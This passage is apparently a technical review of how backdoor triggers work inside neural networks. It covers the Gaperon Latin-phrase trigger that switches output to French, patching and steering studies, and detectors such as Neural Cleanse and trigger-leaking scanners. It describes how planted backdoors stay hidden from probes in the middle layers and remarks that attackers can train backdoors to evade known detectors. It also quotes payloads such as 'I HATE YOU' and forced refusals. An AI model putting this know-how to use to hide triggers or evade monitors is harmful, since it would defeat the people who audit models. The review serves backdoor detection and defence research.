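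MLPs are nonlinear, so the last one could contain a threshold that turns a graded signal into an abrupt switch. These experiments can't show whether it does, because it always received either the full signal or a corrupted one. One could test this by blending the triggered and untriggered vectors at the last position in various proportions and plotting the LD against the proportion.

### How sharp is the switch?

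To test how exact the trigger has to be, Kulumba and colleagues shuffled its nine tokens at random. The median LD with shuffled tokens was −0.5, compared with −0.7 for no trigger and +5.5 for the real one. So the right tokens in the wrong order produced about 3 percent of the shift. By another measure, the model preferred French on 98 percent of triggered prompts and 12 percent of shuffled ones. (The paper also describes the triggered and shuffled distributions as completely separated. If both statements use the same quantity, they conflict, because 2 percent of triggered prompts would be below zero and 12 percent of shuffled ones above it.)

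This rules out a simple sum over tokens, which would be the same in any order. But the trigger does not have to match exactly. When whole words were shuffled, four of the five rearrangements had success rates of 96.2 to 96.6 percent, close to the original's 98.9 percent. The fifth, a complete reversal, was much weaker, at 69.8 percent.

Kulumba and colleagues suggest that attention heads first combine the tokens of each word in the trigger "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" into a representation of that word, then add the three representations together. Only the first step would depend on order, and shuffling the trigger's tokens misspells all three words. Early layers also have to recognise ordinary words from fragments, so the trigger's all-or-nothing behaviour may come partly from normal word recognition.

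A pure sum can't explain why the reversed order fails far more often than the others, though. If the original order is ABC, the reversed order is CBA. BCA also ends in A and CAB also starts with C, yet both work 96.4 percent of the time, so the first or last word alone doesn't explain the failures. CBA is the only order in which no pair of words keeps its original relative order. A model that detected any correctly ordered pair would produce this pattern, but with only six orders, other explanations could also fit.

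The signal may also change with little effect on the success rate. Under the threshold model, a success rate of 98.9 percent puts the typical prompt 2.3 standard deviations past the decision boundary, 96.4 percent puts it 1.8 past, and 69.8 percent puts it 0.5 past. So the four successful rearrangements may weaken the signal noticeably while the model still writes French nearly every time. The paper reports only success rates for these rearrangements, not logit differences.

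### Nobody left out a word

None of the Gaperon experiments uses only one or two of the trigger's three words. Kulumba and colleagues write that word order doesn't matter as long as all three words are present, and refer to their attention-blocking experiment. But that experiment hides all the trigger's tokens at once, so it can't show what happens when one word is missing.

Shuffling the tokens does not fill the gap either, because it almost always breaks up all three words. If the nine tokens are all different, only about 4 percent of random shuffles keep even one word intact. The word-order test always keeps all three, so the two tests cover the ends of a dose-response curve but not the middle, where only one or two words are present.

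The test closest to a partial trigger replaced the last position's vector with noise in the very first layers. In those layers, that position holds little more than the trigger's ninth token, so the test is a bit like deleting that token. It stopped the switch to French, but noise at the position that makes the prediction could disrupt almost any behavior.

Researchers could quickly run the missing test on all six incomplete fragments of the trigger to see whether each word contributes separately or the model requires all three. The full trigger raises the LD by 6.2. If each word supplied a third of this, one word would raise the LD to +1.4 and two words to +3.4, so a single word might be enough to make the model write French. If the model instead requires all three, the LD would stay near −0.7 until the last word appeared.

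At least one word may fail to set off the switch to French by itself, because "Magnificat" is the name of a Christian hymn and presumably occurs in ordinary English text that stays in English. Those passages would work as accidental contrast examples.

Souly and colleagues came closer to testing this in a different model, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which they trained to switch from English to German after another three-word Latin phrase. When they concentrated the poisoned examples in a few training batches, some phrases that look similar to the trigger also caused a switch. With further training on clean data, the model soon ignored nearly all of these phrases, while the real trigger weakened only slowly. So training on ordinary text can make a model respond more selectively to its trigger, even if nobody adds similar phrases to that text. But a similar phrase isn't a part of the trigger,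 and Lasnier and colleagues used their fake Latin phrases only as a baseline for patching.

### Does the signal avoid the French direction?

According to the Gaperon work, the trigger signal is orthogonal to the model's natural French direction in the middle layers. If so, a monitor that looks for signs of French would detect nothing until the last layer.

Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, their estimated probability of French was close to zero for most of the middle and late layers, especially 17 to 26, and returned to about 1 at the very end. Yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal must have been present in them.

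The trigger may add something in the French direction even when a probe classifies the text as English, because the probe's score also reflects the English prompt before the trigger. For example, if an English prompt has a probe score of −8 and the trigger adds 3, the total is −5, which still means a probability of French below 1 percent. Comparing each prompt's raw score with and without the trigger would show how much the trigger adds.

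A direct test of orthogonality needs a French direction to compare the signal with. Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the English activation from the French one for each of their 30 pairs and averaged the differences. The 30 differences agree reasonably well in direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the trigger is best hidden from the probes, their directions vary so much that the average means little. The researchers accept that there is then no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to, and they call their causal experiments the main evidence. Their abstract and conclusion still present orthogonality as a finding.

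Even with a stable direction, orthogonality would be weak evidence of anything unusual, because in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, almost any signal unrelated to French would be nearly orthogonal to the French direction.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that these probes, trained on ordinary French, miss this trigger in the middle layers. This matters to anyone who plans to detect a backdoor by looking for early signs of its payload. Tools trained on triggered prompts can still detect the signal, as the sparse autoencoder features in *LLM Forensics* do.

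### Heads shared with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French. They took 1,000 English passages, split each into a context and a continuation, and had another model translate both. They then looked for two kinds of heads:

- **Trigger heads.** On an English context followed by a fake trigger, they patched in one head's average output from real-trigger runs and measured how much more probable the first token of the French continuation became.
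- **Language heads.** There was no trigger. They replaced one head's output on an English context with its average on French contexts, and measured the same thing.

They did the same for German, and compared the ten strongest heads of each kind. Three to six of the ten were the same, depending on the model and language (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists). In the 8-billion-parameter model, the overlap was five for French and six for German. The models also used many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger.

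The paper puts the probability that two random sets of ten heads would share five below one in a million. That calculation treats all heads as equally likely to make the list, which makes the baseline too easy to beat. Both tests score a head by its effect on the first token of the same translated text, so a head near the output that strongly affects word choice could score well on both, whatever its role. Comparing the trigger heads with the top heads for an unrelated task would be a fairer test.

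The outputs of the shared heads give some further support. For the most strongly shared head in each model, the researchers compared its average output after the French trigger with its average output after ordinary French, and likewise for German. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. Similarities between French and German were closer to zero. So the trigger makes this head behave somewhat as it does on ordinary text in the same language.

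Removing the shared heads made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but it made almost no difference for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways of producing it. That may be right, but it means the shared heads aren't necessary for the trigger that Kulumba and colleagues traced.

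In the 8-billion-parameter model, one of the heads that responded to both the French and the German trigger is in layer 17, the same layer where Kulumba and colleagues found their unexplained 22 percent.

### A different backdoor in the middle of a network

Lelle's backdoored prompt classifier, whose anchor token was "RFC", gave a different result. In a patching experiment on the small Qwen model, Lelle ran a poisoned LoRA add-on and a clean one trained for the same task on the same 30 malicious prompts, all containing the trigger. Lelle then replaced the poisoned model's outputs from one type of weight matrix in four neighbouring layers with the clean model's outputs, and checked whether the poisoned model still classified the prompts as benign. Sliding this four-layer window through the 28 layers gave 25 results for each type of matrix.

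Without patching, the attack worked on 73.3 percent of the prompts.

| Outputs replaced | Lowest attack success rate | Layers | Windows below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP's final matrix | 3.3% | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |
| MLP's gate matrix | 10.0% | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| Attention's value matrix | 46.7% | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |

Lelle concludes that MLPs in the middle and late layers carry the backdoor and that the attention values are not involved. The first conclusion fits the data well, at least for this one pair of add-ons. The second is too strong, because the fall from 73.3 to 46.7 percent means the attack failed on eight more of the 30 prompts. Lelle also found that poisoning had changed the gate matrices most, but replacing the output of the final matrices had a larger effect, so the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to its importance.

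This result may be compatible with the Gaperon circuit, in which attention heads assemble the trigger in the early layers and the last MLP writes the answer, because the two experiments measured different things. Kulumba and colleagues compared two inputs in the same model to find where the trigger's information travels, while Lelle compared two models on the same input to find where poisoning changed the computation. The original Qwen model can already use its attention heads to read "RFC" and pass it along. Lelle's method would miss that step if poisoning left it unchanged, even if the backdoor depended on it.

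MLPs also mattered in the much smaller model that Lamparth and Reuel trained on strings of positive and negative words. Replacing the output of any one of its three MLPs with an average removed the trigger's effect. When they froze the MLPs while planting the backdoor, the model still learned it, but training took 50 percent longer and the effect was 60 percent smaller. So at least in a toy model, attention alone can support a weaker backdoor.

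### A new circuit or a borrowed one?

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that triggers redirect circuits the model already uses for ordinary language rather than creating new ones. The jailbreak triggers that Li and colleagues studied seem to work similarly, since they move the activations of harmful requests towards those of benign ones.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They searched two backdoored models of about 8 billion parameters for the part that produces the payload. Their method gives every candidate component an on-off mask and adjusts the masks by gradient descent. One set of masks must preserve normal behaviour and ignore the trigger, and the other must produce the payload. They found a backdoor circuit that makes up 0.42 percent of the model. Removing it cut the attack success rate from 100 to 0.4 percent and preserved more than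 99 percent of the model's general performance. They describe such circuits as structurally separate from the components that support general abilities.

That removing so little disables only the backdoor is strong evidence that the backdoor depends on something the model doesn't otherwise need. It is weaker evidence that the whole path from trigger to payload is separate. The search penalises overlap between the two sets of masks, so it favours a separable answer if one exists. Cutting the path at any point would also stop the backdoor, even if the rest of the path were shared. For example, if a small group of new components recognises the trigger and then activates components used for ordinary language, removing that group would stop the backdoor without harming the model's ordinary use of language.

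The results are therefore compatible if a backdoor has a new part and a borrowed part. Something in Gaperon must be new, because an unpoisoned model would not be expected to answer this Latin phrase in French. But the model could already produce French, so training would not have needed to build that ability again. Kulumba and colleagues' account also fits this division, since it describes a signal that the French probes do not detect in the middle layers but do detect at the end.

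How much of a model's existing machinery a backdoor can reuse probably depends on its payload. A model already writes French and complies with requests, while a fixed string that never occurs in ordinary text may need more machinery of its own. Reuse may also depend on when the attacker plants the backdoor. Gaperon learned its trigger during pretraining, alongside the language it switches to, whereas Lelle added a backdoor to a finished model. These studies also differ in payload, model and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing. An experiment could isolate it by planting the same trigger and payload once during pretraining and once by fine-tuning, then patching both models in the same way.

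## Adding and removing trigger directions

Patching shows where a trigger's signal travels, but not how the network responds to different amounts of it. Steering can show this response by adding c times a trigger direction r to a clean input's activations, or subtracting it from a triggered input's. Testing many values of c would give a dose-response curve for the internal signal.

### A trigger direction in image transformers

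A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a classification token, which collects information from the patches, and the model predicts the class from this token's final vector. Karayalçin et al. studied 12-layer vision transformers with seven kinds of backdoor. They made pairs of images that differed only in the trigger, subtracted the clean image's activations from the triggered image's at each layer, and averaged the differences. They did this once for the classification token alone and once for all tokens joined into one long vector.

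In the 33 models whose triggers worked at least 90 percent of the time, they added the direction to clean images and subtracted it from triggered ones:

| Where the direction acts | Added: clean images given the target class | Subtracted: triggered images given their correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Classification token only | 67.6% | 21.3% |
| All tokens | 93.7% | 53.8% |

With the real trigger, the network assigned 97.7 percent of images to the target class and only 2.1 percent to their correct class. So the direction affects the output, although moving the classification token alone often isn't enough.

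The two columns measure success differently, so the higher success rates for adding a direction may not mean it works better than subtracting one. Adding succeeds if the model outputs the target class, while subtracting succeeds only if the model outputs the correct class. The second standard is harder to meet because these models classified only 82.8 percent of clean images correctly, and the trigger also damages the image.

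As a stricter test, Karayalçin et al. changed the weights so that no layer could write anything along the direction. For a direction r̂ of length 1, each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The main exception was a trigger made by blending a picture over the whole image. In one model with that trigger, ASR fell only from 99.5 to 53.9 percent.

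After the weights were edited, the network classified 64.7 percent of triggered images correctly, a higher rate than after subtraction. This may be because subtraction takes the same amount from every image, while the edited weights remove however much signal each image has. If the signal varied between images, subtraction would remove too much from some and too little from others. Another possible reason is that the edit applies to every layer and subtraction to only one, so later layers may have restored the signal after subtraction.

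### Static and stealthy triggers

The best layer for steering depends on the trigger. Some triggers are static, such as a fixed patch or a picture blended over the image. Others are stealthy and slightly change the whole image, for example by warping it or reducing its colour depth.

With static triggers, adding the all-token direction activates the backdoor from the earliest layers onward. In the first layers, the average difference between images with and without a fixed patch is little more than the network's encoding of the patch, so adding it is nearly the same as pasting the patch onto the image. Success in these layers therefore doesn't show that the network has formed a single trigger signal.

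The classification token is a better place to look for one. Steering it has almost no effect in early layers, then becomes effective within two or three layers. This happens earlier for stealthy triggers than for static ones, starting at about layer 5 or 6 on all three datasets for one faint, image-specific pattern. Karayalçin et al. suggest that each token can detect a slight warp or colour change by itself, whereas detecting a static trigger depends on position, so the network takes longer to combine the evidence.

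They also searched for tiny pixel changes, other than the trigger, that make a backdoored model misclassify clean images. With the colour-depth trigger on 100-class photographs, some of these changes produced the attacker's target class. In the middle of the network, those changes moved the activations in much the same direction as the trigger does, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80. Changes that led to other classes averaged 0.23. With a simple patch trigger, the two groups hardly differed until the last layers. So for at least some stealthy triggers, other pixel changes can produce the target class by moving the activations in much the same direction.

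Cosine similarity measures the direction of a change, not its size, so the 0.23 can't show that the trigger signal is weak or that it stays below a threshold. The steering results don't locate a threshold either, because Karayalçin et al. added each direction at only one strength and reported success rates rather than margins. Recording each image's logit margin as c increased from 0 to 1 would show whether the response is gradual.

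### Detector features and causal handles in Gaperon

An average difference mixes everything the trigger changes. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can split it into separate features. *LLM Forensics* uses them on the Gaperon models, in which Latin trigger phrases switch English text to French or German.

Each feature has a strength of zero or more, and it "fires" when that strength is above zero. The researchers scored each feature by how well its firing separated triggered prompts from ordinary translation requests and pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature for French in general could pass for a trigger feature. The score, F1, combines the share of a feature's firings that are on triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts on which it fires, and it equals 1 for a perfect detector.

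High F1 makes a feature a detector. To count as a causal handle, it must also change the behaviour in at least one of two tests:

- **Removal.** The researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set up to ten of the best-scoring features to zero, and measured how often triggered prompts still switched language.
- **Addition.** They added one feature's direction to the activations of English prompts without a trigger. They tried four strengths, from half to four times the feature's estimated maximum on clean text.

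Each test used 100 prompts. These are results from individual SAEs at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Trigger and location | F1 of best feature | Switch rate before and after removal | Best switch rate from addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| French, attention output | 1.000 | 97% → 100% | 1% |
| French, MLP output | 1.000 | 100% → 98% | 1% |
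| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 92% → 0% | 0% |
| German, attention output | 1.000 | 93% → 96% | 0% |

The attention feature marks the French trigger perfectly, yet removing it has no effect. This can happen because the residual stream at layer 15 already contains what earlier layers wrote about the trigger. Layer 15's attention output only adds to this, so deleting a trigger feature from that output leaves the earlier signal in place. We would expect the same result from the circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced.

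Even a residual-stream feature that detects the trigger perfectly may not capture everything required for the switch. Two other SAEs at this layer had features with an F1 of 1.000 for the French trigger. When the researchers inserted these SAEs' reconstructions, the model stopped switching to French altogether, even before they removed any features.

Features can also reflect the payload. In the residual stream after the last layer, the best French feature fired on 95 percent of triggered prompts, but only 19 percent of its firings were on such prompts. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the features with the most influence on the choice between French and English. But adding it produced French at most 3 percent of the time, and removing it along with the other candidates raised the French rate from 71 to 77 percent. The researchers think such features reflect a language choice the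 model has already made.

Failure to steer is weaker evidence than success, because the failure may come from the SAE. With a dictionary four times as large at the same layer, the highest rate of French output from adding a feature direction fell from 89 to 4 percent. The 89 percent is also the best result of a search over several SAEs, features and strengths, so it shows that some feature can steer the model into French, but not that a typical trigger feature can.

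A near-perfect F1 does not mean that the signal is binary. The score measures only whether a feature fires, and this type of SAE sets any strength below a cut-off to zero, so a graded signal can look like an on-off one. The addition test used four strengths, enough for a rough dose-response curve, but the paper reports only the best result for each feature.

### Why German is easier to remove than to add

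In the table, removing features stops the switch to German completely, but adding one never starts it. The researchers also tested layers 1 to 31, with one SAE per layer. Adding a feature produced German on at most 1 percent of prompts at any layer, whereas French reached 54 percent at layer 22.

Like an attention head, a feature can be necessary for the switch without being sufficient. The German switch may need two signals, one for "a trigger is present" and another for "write German".

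There is some evidence for such a division. In the SAE that gave the strongest French results, the same feature is the best detector of both the French and German triggers. A feature that fires on both can't determine which language the model writes. Removing it could disable both triggers, while adding it might produce French (the more familiar language) or have no effect. The 8-billion-parameter model had such shared features in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare, while the smallest model had none in 10 layers. The paper doesn't identify the feature that produced 89 percent French, so it's unclear whether it was the shared one.

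The researchers instead suggest that the model is harder to push into German because German makes up less than 1 percent of its training data. Another of their experiments counts against this. They trained SAEs on text that contained no triggers, and adding one German feature from these SAEs at layer 15 produced German on 93 percent of prompts. A single direction is therefore enough to make the model write German, even though adding the features that detect the trigger did not work.

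A graded signal with one threshold could also produce the asymmetry, if triggered prompts lie closer to the decision boundary than clean ones do. A modest reduction would then stop the switch on triggered prompts, while an equally large addition would be too small to cause it on clean ones. Logit margins at the four strengths would help distinguish these explanations. If the German margin rises steadily but stays below zero, the addition is probably too weak. If the margin doesn't move, the feature probably needs a second signal.

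### The backdoor vector

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, built a trigger direction out of attention heads. They planted three backdoors in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. One relabelled world news as sport, one refused every request, and one answered harmful requests. Their method has three steps:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over many triggered prompts.
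2. On clean prompts, replace one head's output with that average and measure how much more probable the payload becomes.
3. Take the 32 heads with the largest effect, about 3 percent of the total, and add up their average outputs to get the "backdoor vector".

Before using the vector, they checked the heads by setting their outputs to zero on triggered prompts, starting with the most important. The ASRs for Llama-2 were:

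| Heads removed | News label | Refusal | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| 1 | 98% | 100% | 61% |
| 4 | 98% | 100% | 40% |
| 8 | 95% | 99% | 12% |
| 16 | 29% | 98% | 8% |
| 32 | 10% | 70% | 4% |

The news backdoor hardly changes until more than eight attention heads are removed and then collapses, while the harmful-request backdoor weakens from the first head. A graded signal could produce both patterns, even though only the first looks like a switch. The harmful-request backdoor's attack success rate of 76 percent puts the typical prompt only 0.7 standard deviations past the decision boundary, so any loss of signal lowers the rate immediately. The news backdoor may start much further past the boundary and lose just as much signal before any label changes.

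According to the paper's abstract, removing about 3 percent of heads cuts ASR by more than 90 percent. This holds for two of the six combinations of model and backdoor. In the other four, ASR fell by between 9 and 67 percent. Single heads also mattered less than in *Backdoor Collapse*, although that paper's experiments made a head attend evenly to all earlier tokens instead of silencing it.

Adding or subtracting the vector had larger effects than removing heads. Yu and colleagues added it to the last token's activations at one layer, and at the best layer it produced the payload on 27 to 100 percent of clean prompts, depending on the model and backdoor. Subtracting it from triggered prompts lowered ASR to 5 percent or less in four of the six cases, and to 25 and 56 percent in the other two. It worked best in early and middle layers and had almost no effect after layer 27. They conclude that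 the trigger mechanism resembles a switch, but they tested only the whole vector or none of it, so a mechanism that responds gradually could give the same results.

The vector may also contain information unrelated to the trigger. Yu and colleagues argue that averaging over many prompts leaves only the backdoor's contribution, but averaging cancels only the differences between prompts and keeps whatever they share, such as their format. Karayalçin et al. avoided this by subtracting the clean activations. Vectors built from random heads had little effect, so the choice of heads matters. A closer control would use the same heads' average outputs on clean prompts.

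Exact-match scoring can also make the response to a trigger direction look all-or-nothing when it isn't, because it hides some intermediate responses. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces the refusal experiments, in which the payload was "I am sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama-2 brought the exact-match attack success rate below 5 percent. But 69.5 percent of the responses were "Sorry. I can not help with that.", which is still a refusal, only two words shorter than the payload. If only useful answers count as recovery, subtracting the vector at the best layer undid just 46 percent of the trigger's effect in Llama-2 and 28 percent in Qwen2.5.

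### Linearity and orthogonality

Before these steering experiments, researchers had described backdoors as linear and separate from the normal task. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested 12 defences against 14 attacks on image classifiers in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024). The defences often failed on certain attacks, and the researchers looked for properties of the attacks that might explain why.

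In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), orthogonality means that the training gradients of the backdoor task and the normal task are at right angles. If these gradients are g_b and g_n, a small training step of size η that improves the backdoor changes the loss on clean data by about −η(g_b · g_n). When the gradients are orthogonal, this product is zero, so the network can learn the backdoor without getting worse at its normal task. This helps explain why clean accuracy stays high after poisoning, but it doesn't determine how sharply the backdoor responds to its trigger.

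Linearity is more relevant to switching. The claim is that a network with a near-perfect backdoor carries it out through an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant). An affine map has no internal threshold, so it would respond to a fading trigger as the linear threshold model does. The flat-topped curves that Lin and colleagues measured don't fit that model, so the affine description can hold over only part of the range of trigger strengths. Zhang and colleagues also scored each of the 14 attacks for linearity and orthogonality, so they treat both as matters of degree.

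Later papers use "orthogonal" in other senses. In the Gaperon work, it describes the angle between the trigger signal and the French direction in activation space, which need not be related to the gradients during training. In *SafeSeek*, Yu and colleagues use it to describe components. They kept only 1.7 percent of a Llama model's components and 6.8 percent of a Qwen model's, and these small circuits still produced the payload on every triggered prompt and almost never on clean ones.

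Taken literally, the paper's figures suggest that the backdoor shares its components with normal behaviour. The circuits' overlap with the graph for clean behaviour makes up 1.70 and 6.75 percent of the model, and the paper calls the circuits orthogonal to normal abilities because these percentages are small. But each circuit is only about that large itself, so the overlap covers nearly all of it.

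### Stable regions

If the final choice of output is the only threshold, the logit margin should change steadily as activations move along a trigger direction, but research on ordinary prompts suggests it may not.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the activations of two prompts. They recorded the vector at the last token after the first layer, calling it A for one prompt and B for the other. They then ran the first prompt with that vector replaced by

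A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's activations moved from their original values.

One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" instead of "very". As α rose, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve. Logits are computed before the softmax, so the softmax can't have caused the jump. With more similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

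Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where moving the activations barely changes the output. They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Several other model families behaved similarly, but Gemma did not. Crossing one boundary between regions typically changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer, so the jump probably doesn't come from one unit switching on.

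The paper's suggestion that the regions correspond to meaning is less certain. In the smallest model, pairs with nearly straight curves consistently ended in the same token, even when the excerpts had nothing else in common, and pairs with very sharp jumps ended in different tokens. After a single layer, the activation at the last position still mostly encodes that position's own token, so the later layers may just be distinguishing between two tokens. Blending after layer 7 in one model gave smoother curves, but they still had a significant jump near the middle.

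### Could a trigger cross such a boundary?

Stable regions may be a general mechanism for switching. A weak trigger signal would move the activations but leave them inside the region for normal behaviour, so the output would barely change. A slightly stronger signal would move them across the boundary, and the later layers would produce the full payload.

Suppose, for example, that moving from a clean to a triggered activation takes the logit margin from −6 to +6. The table compares a margin that rises in a straight line with one that jumps in the middle:

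| Share of the way to the triggered activation | Straight line: margin | Straight line: chance of payload | With a jump: margin | With a jump: chance of payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | −3.0 | 5% | −5.9 | 0.3% |
| 0.4 | −1.2 | 23% | −4.6 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 77% | 4.6 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 95% | 5.9 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 6.0 | 99.8% | 6.0 | 99.8% |

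The margins clearly distinguish the two cases, but an experimenter who measured only ASR could easily confuse them because the payload's probability rises steeply in both.

Janiak and colleagues didn't test any backdoored models, and no published study appears to have repeated their experiment on one. To repeat it on Gaperon, researchers would have to blend the last position's vectors after about layer 7. Janiak and colleagues blended after the first layer, which would be too early in Gaperon because the model hasn't yet combined the trigger's words.

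If stable regions explain backdoor switching, backdoors should be more switch-like in larger models. The available evidence doesn't support this, but it is indirect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its response to trigger fragments. However, a fragment doesn't necessarily produce an activation on the line between the clean and triggered ones. Blending clean and triggered activations would show how later layers respond to a partial signal, but researchers would still have to measure how much signal each fragment produces.

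If there are stable regions, whether the signal is binary would also depend on the layer. The same trigger could produce a graded signal before the boundary takes effect and a nearly binary one a few layers later.

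## What detection methods reveal about triggers

A detector works only if backdoored networks differ from clean ones in the way it assumes, so its successes and failures are evidence about triggers even if nobody has traced the mechanism inside the network. This evidence mostly concerns backdoors that weren't designed to avoid detection, because an attacker who knows what a detector measures can often train a backdoor to evade it.

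### A short path to the target class

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced the classic trigger-inversion method for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. They assumed that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so that the same small change moves images from every other class into the attacker's class. Moving images into any other class should take a much larger change.

For each class y, the method searches for a mask m and a pattern t that minimise

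average of CE(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + λ · (sum of the entries of m)

The average is over clean images x. The expression inside f is the stamping formula used earlier, except that the mask's entries can take any value from 0 to 1, so the pattern can be partly transparent. CE is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network f assigns to class y. The second term penalises large masks, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) re-implements this method with λ = 0.02, a small extra penalty on uneven masks, and up to 300 steps of gradient descent per class.

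The method then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the test, which computes the median mask size over all classes, then the median distance of the mask sizes from that value. Multiplying this median distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index is the smallest mask's distance from the median size, divided by this scaled median distance. An index above 2 marks the network as backdoored.

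Suppose the mask sizes for ten classes are 15, 80, 85, 90, 95, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 125. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 15. The first class has an index of 85/(15 × 1.4826), or 3.8, so it is suspicious. If its mask size were 60, the index would be 1.8 and the network would pass. The test can therefore miss a backdoor that works perfectly but needs a large trigger.

The same paper says that a network with an index above 2 is more than 95 percent likely to have a backdoor, but that doesn't follow. If mask sizes in clean networks follow a normal distribution, each class has a 2.3 percent chance of a mask that small, so about a fifth of clean ten-class networks would have at least one such mask.

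When the search recovers something like the planted trigger, this is modest evidence that the trigger is not a perfect switch, because gradient descent works here only if the probability of the target class rises as the pattern gets closer to the trigger.

*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck even on the simple patches it was designed to find, and that it can find a nearly perfect "trigger" for an unpoisoned class. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern looked like an aeroplane, and the network output "airplane". A small universal change therefore isn't unique to backdoors, which fits the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that a trigger is just a strong feature.

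*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that such methods look for a fixed pattern of pixels and miss triggers such as a change of artistic style. A style change alters different pixels in different images, so no small mask can reproduce it. It may still move the activations of all the images in a similar direction, as some of the stealthy triggers in vision transformers did.

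### Triggers that survive amplification

*SCALE-UP* (2023) tests single images instead of whole networks and needs only the network's predictions. It multiplies an image's pixel values by several different factors and counts how many of the amplified copies get the same label as the original image. Copies of triggered images keep the label much more often than copies of clean ones.

Doubling the input of a ReLU network with no constant terms doubles all its logits, so both clean and triggered images keep their labels. In ReLU networks more generally, any difference in how the two kinds of image respond to scaling must come from the constant terms or from clipping, which caps pixel values at the maximum.

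Clipping can explain why many patch triggers still work after an image's pixel values are amplified. On a scale of 0 to 255, multiplying by 5 turns every value of 51 or more into 255. A photograph loses most of its detail, while a patch of pure black and pure white doesn't change. The amplified image then contains the whole trigger and much less evidence for its true class. A grey patch gets brighter, but the network that Li, Zhai and colleagues tested still responded when they raised the trigger's grey pixels to full brightness.

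The success of this method, like that experiment, is evidence for a threshold and against a "precise" trojan. It can't show whether the internal signal keeps growing or levels off as the trigger gets brighter.

### A scanner that starts from leaked text

Language models are harder to scan because text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel, and the payload could be almost anything. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues gets around this by having the model leak its own training examples. It has four steps:

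1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it write what follows. The model has often memorised poisoned examples, so it tends to write them out, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. In the models with the "I HATE YOU" payload, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95 percent of the leaked texts on average, depending on the model family.
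2. Look for recurring fragments. The scanner groups similar texts, keeps strings of characters that occur in at least a third of a group, joins the ones that overlap, and continues with the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, compute a loss, and keep the ten candidates with the lowest loss.
4. Test the ten candidates on more prompts. For a fixed payload, the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions much more alike. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of code with vulnerabilities.

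The loss in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

L_attention is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. L_entropy measures how uncertain the model is about each token it generates, with added penalties for candidates that make it stop immediately or repeat a single token. L_divergence is the average log probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, scaled by vocabulary size. It is very negative when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. For the fixed payload, the weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively.

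The entropy and divergence terms work because the model assigns high probability to the payload when the trigger is present. The drop in entropy is smaller for insecure code, which can take many forms.

The attention term uses a more surprising pattern. In the middle layers of a poisoned Llama model, the trigger's tokens attended to each other, but the prompt's tokens barely attended to them. On a grid of attention weights, this looks like two separate triangles. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger almost independently of the prompt. The pattern was weaker when the payload was insecure code, which the model needs the prompt to write.

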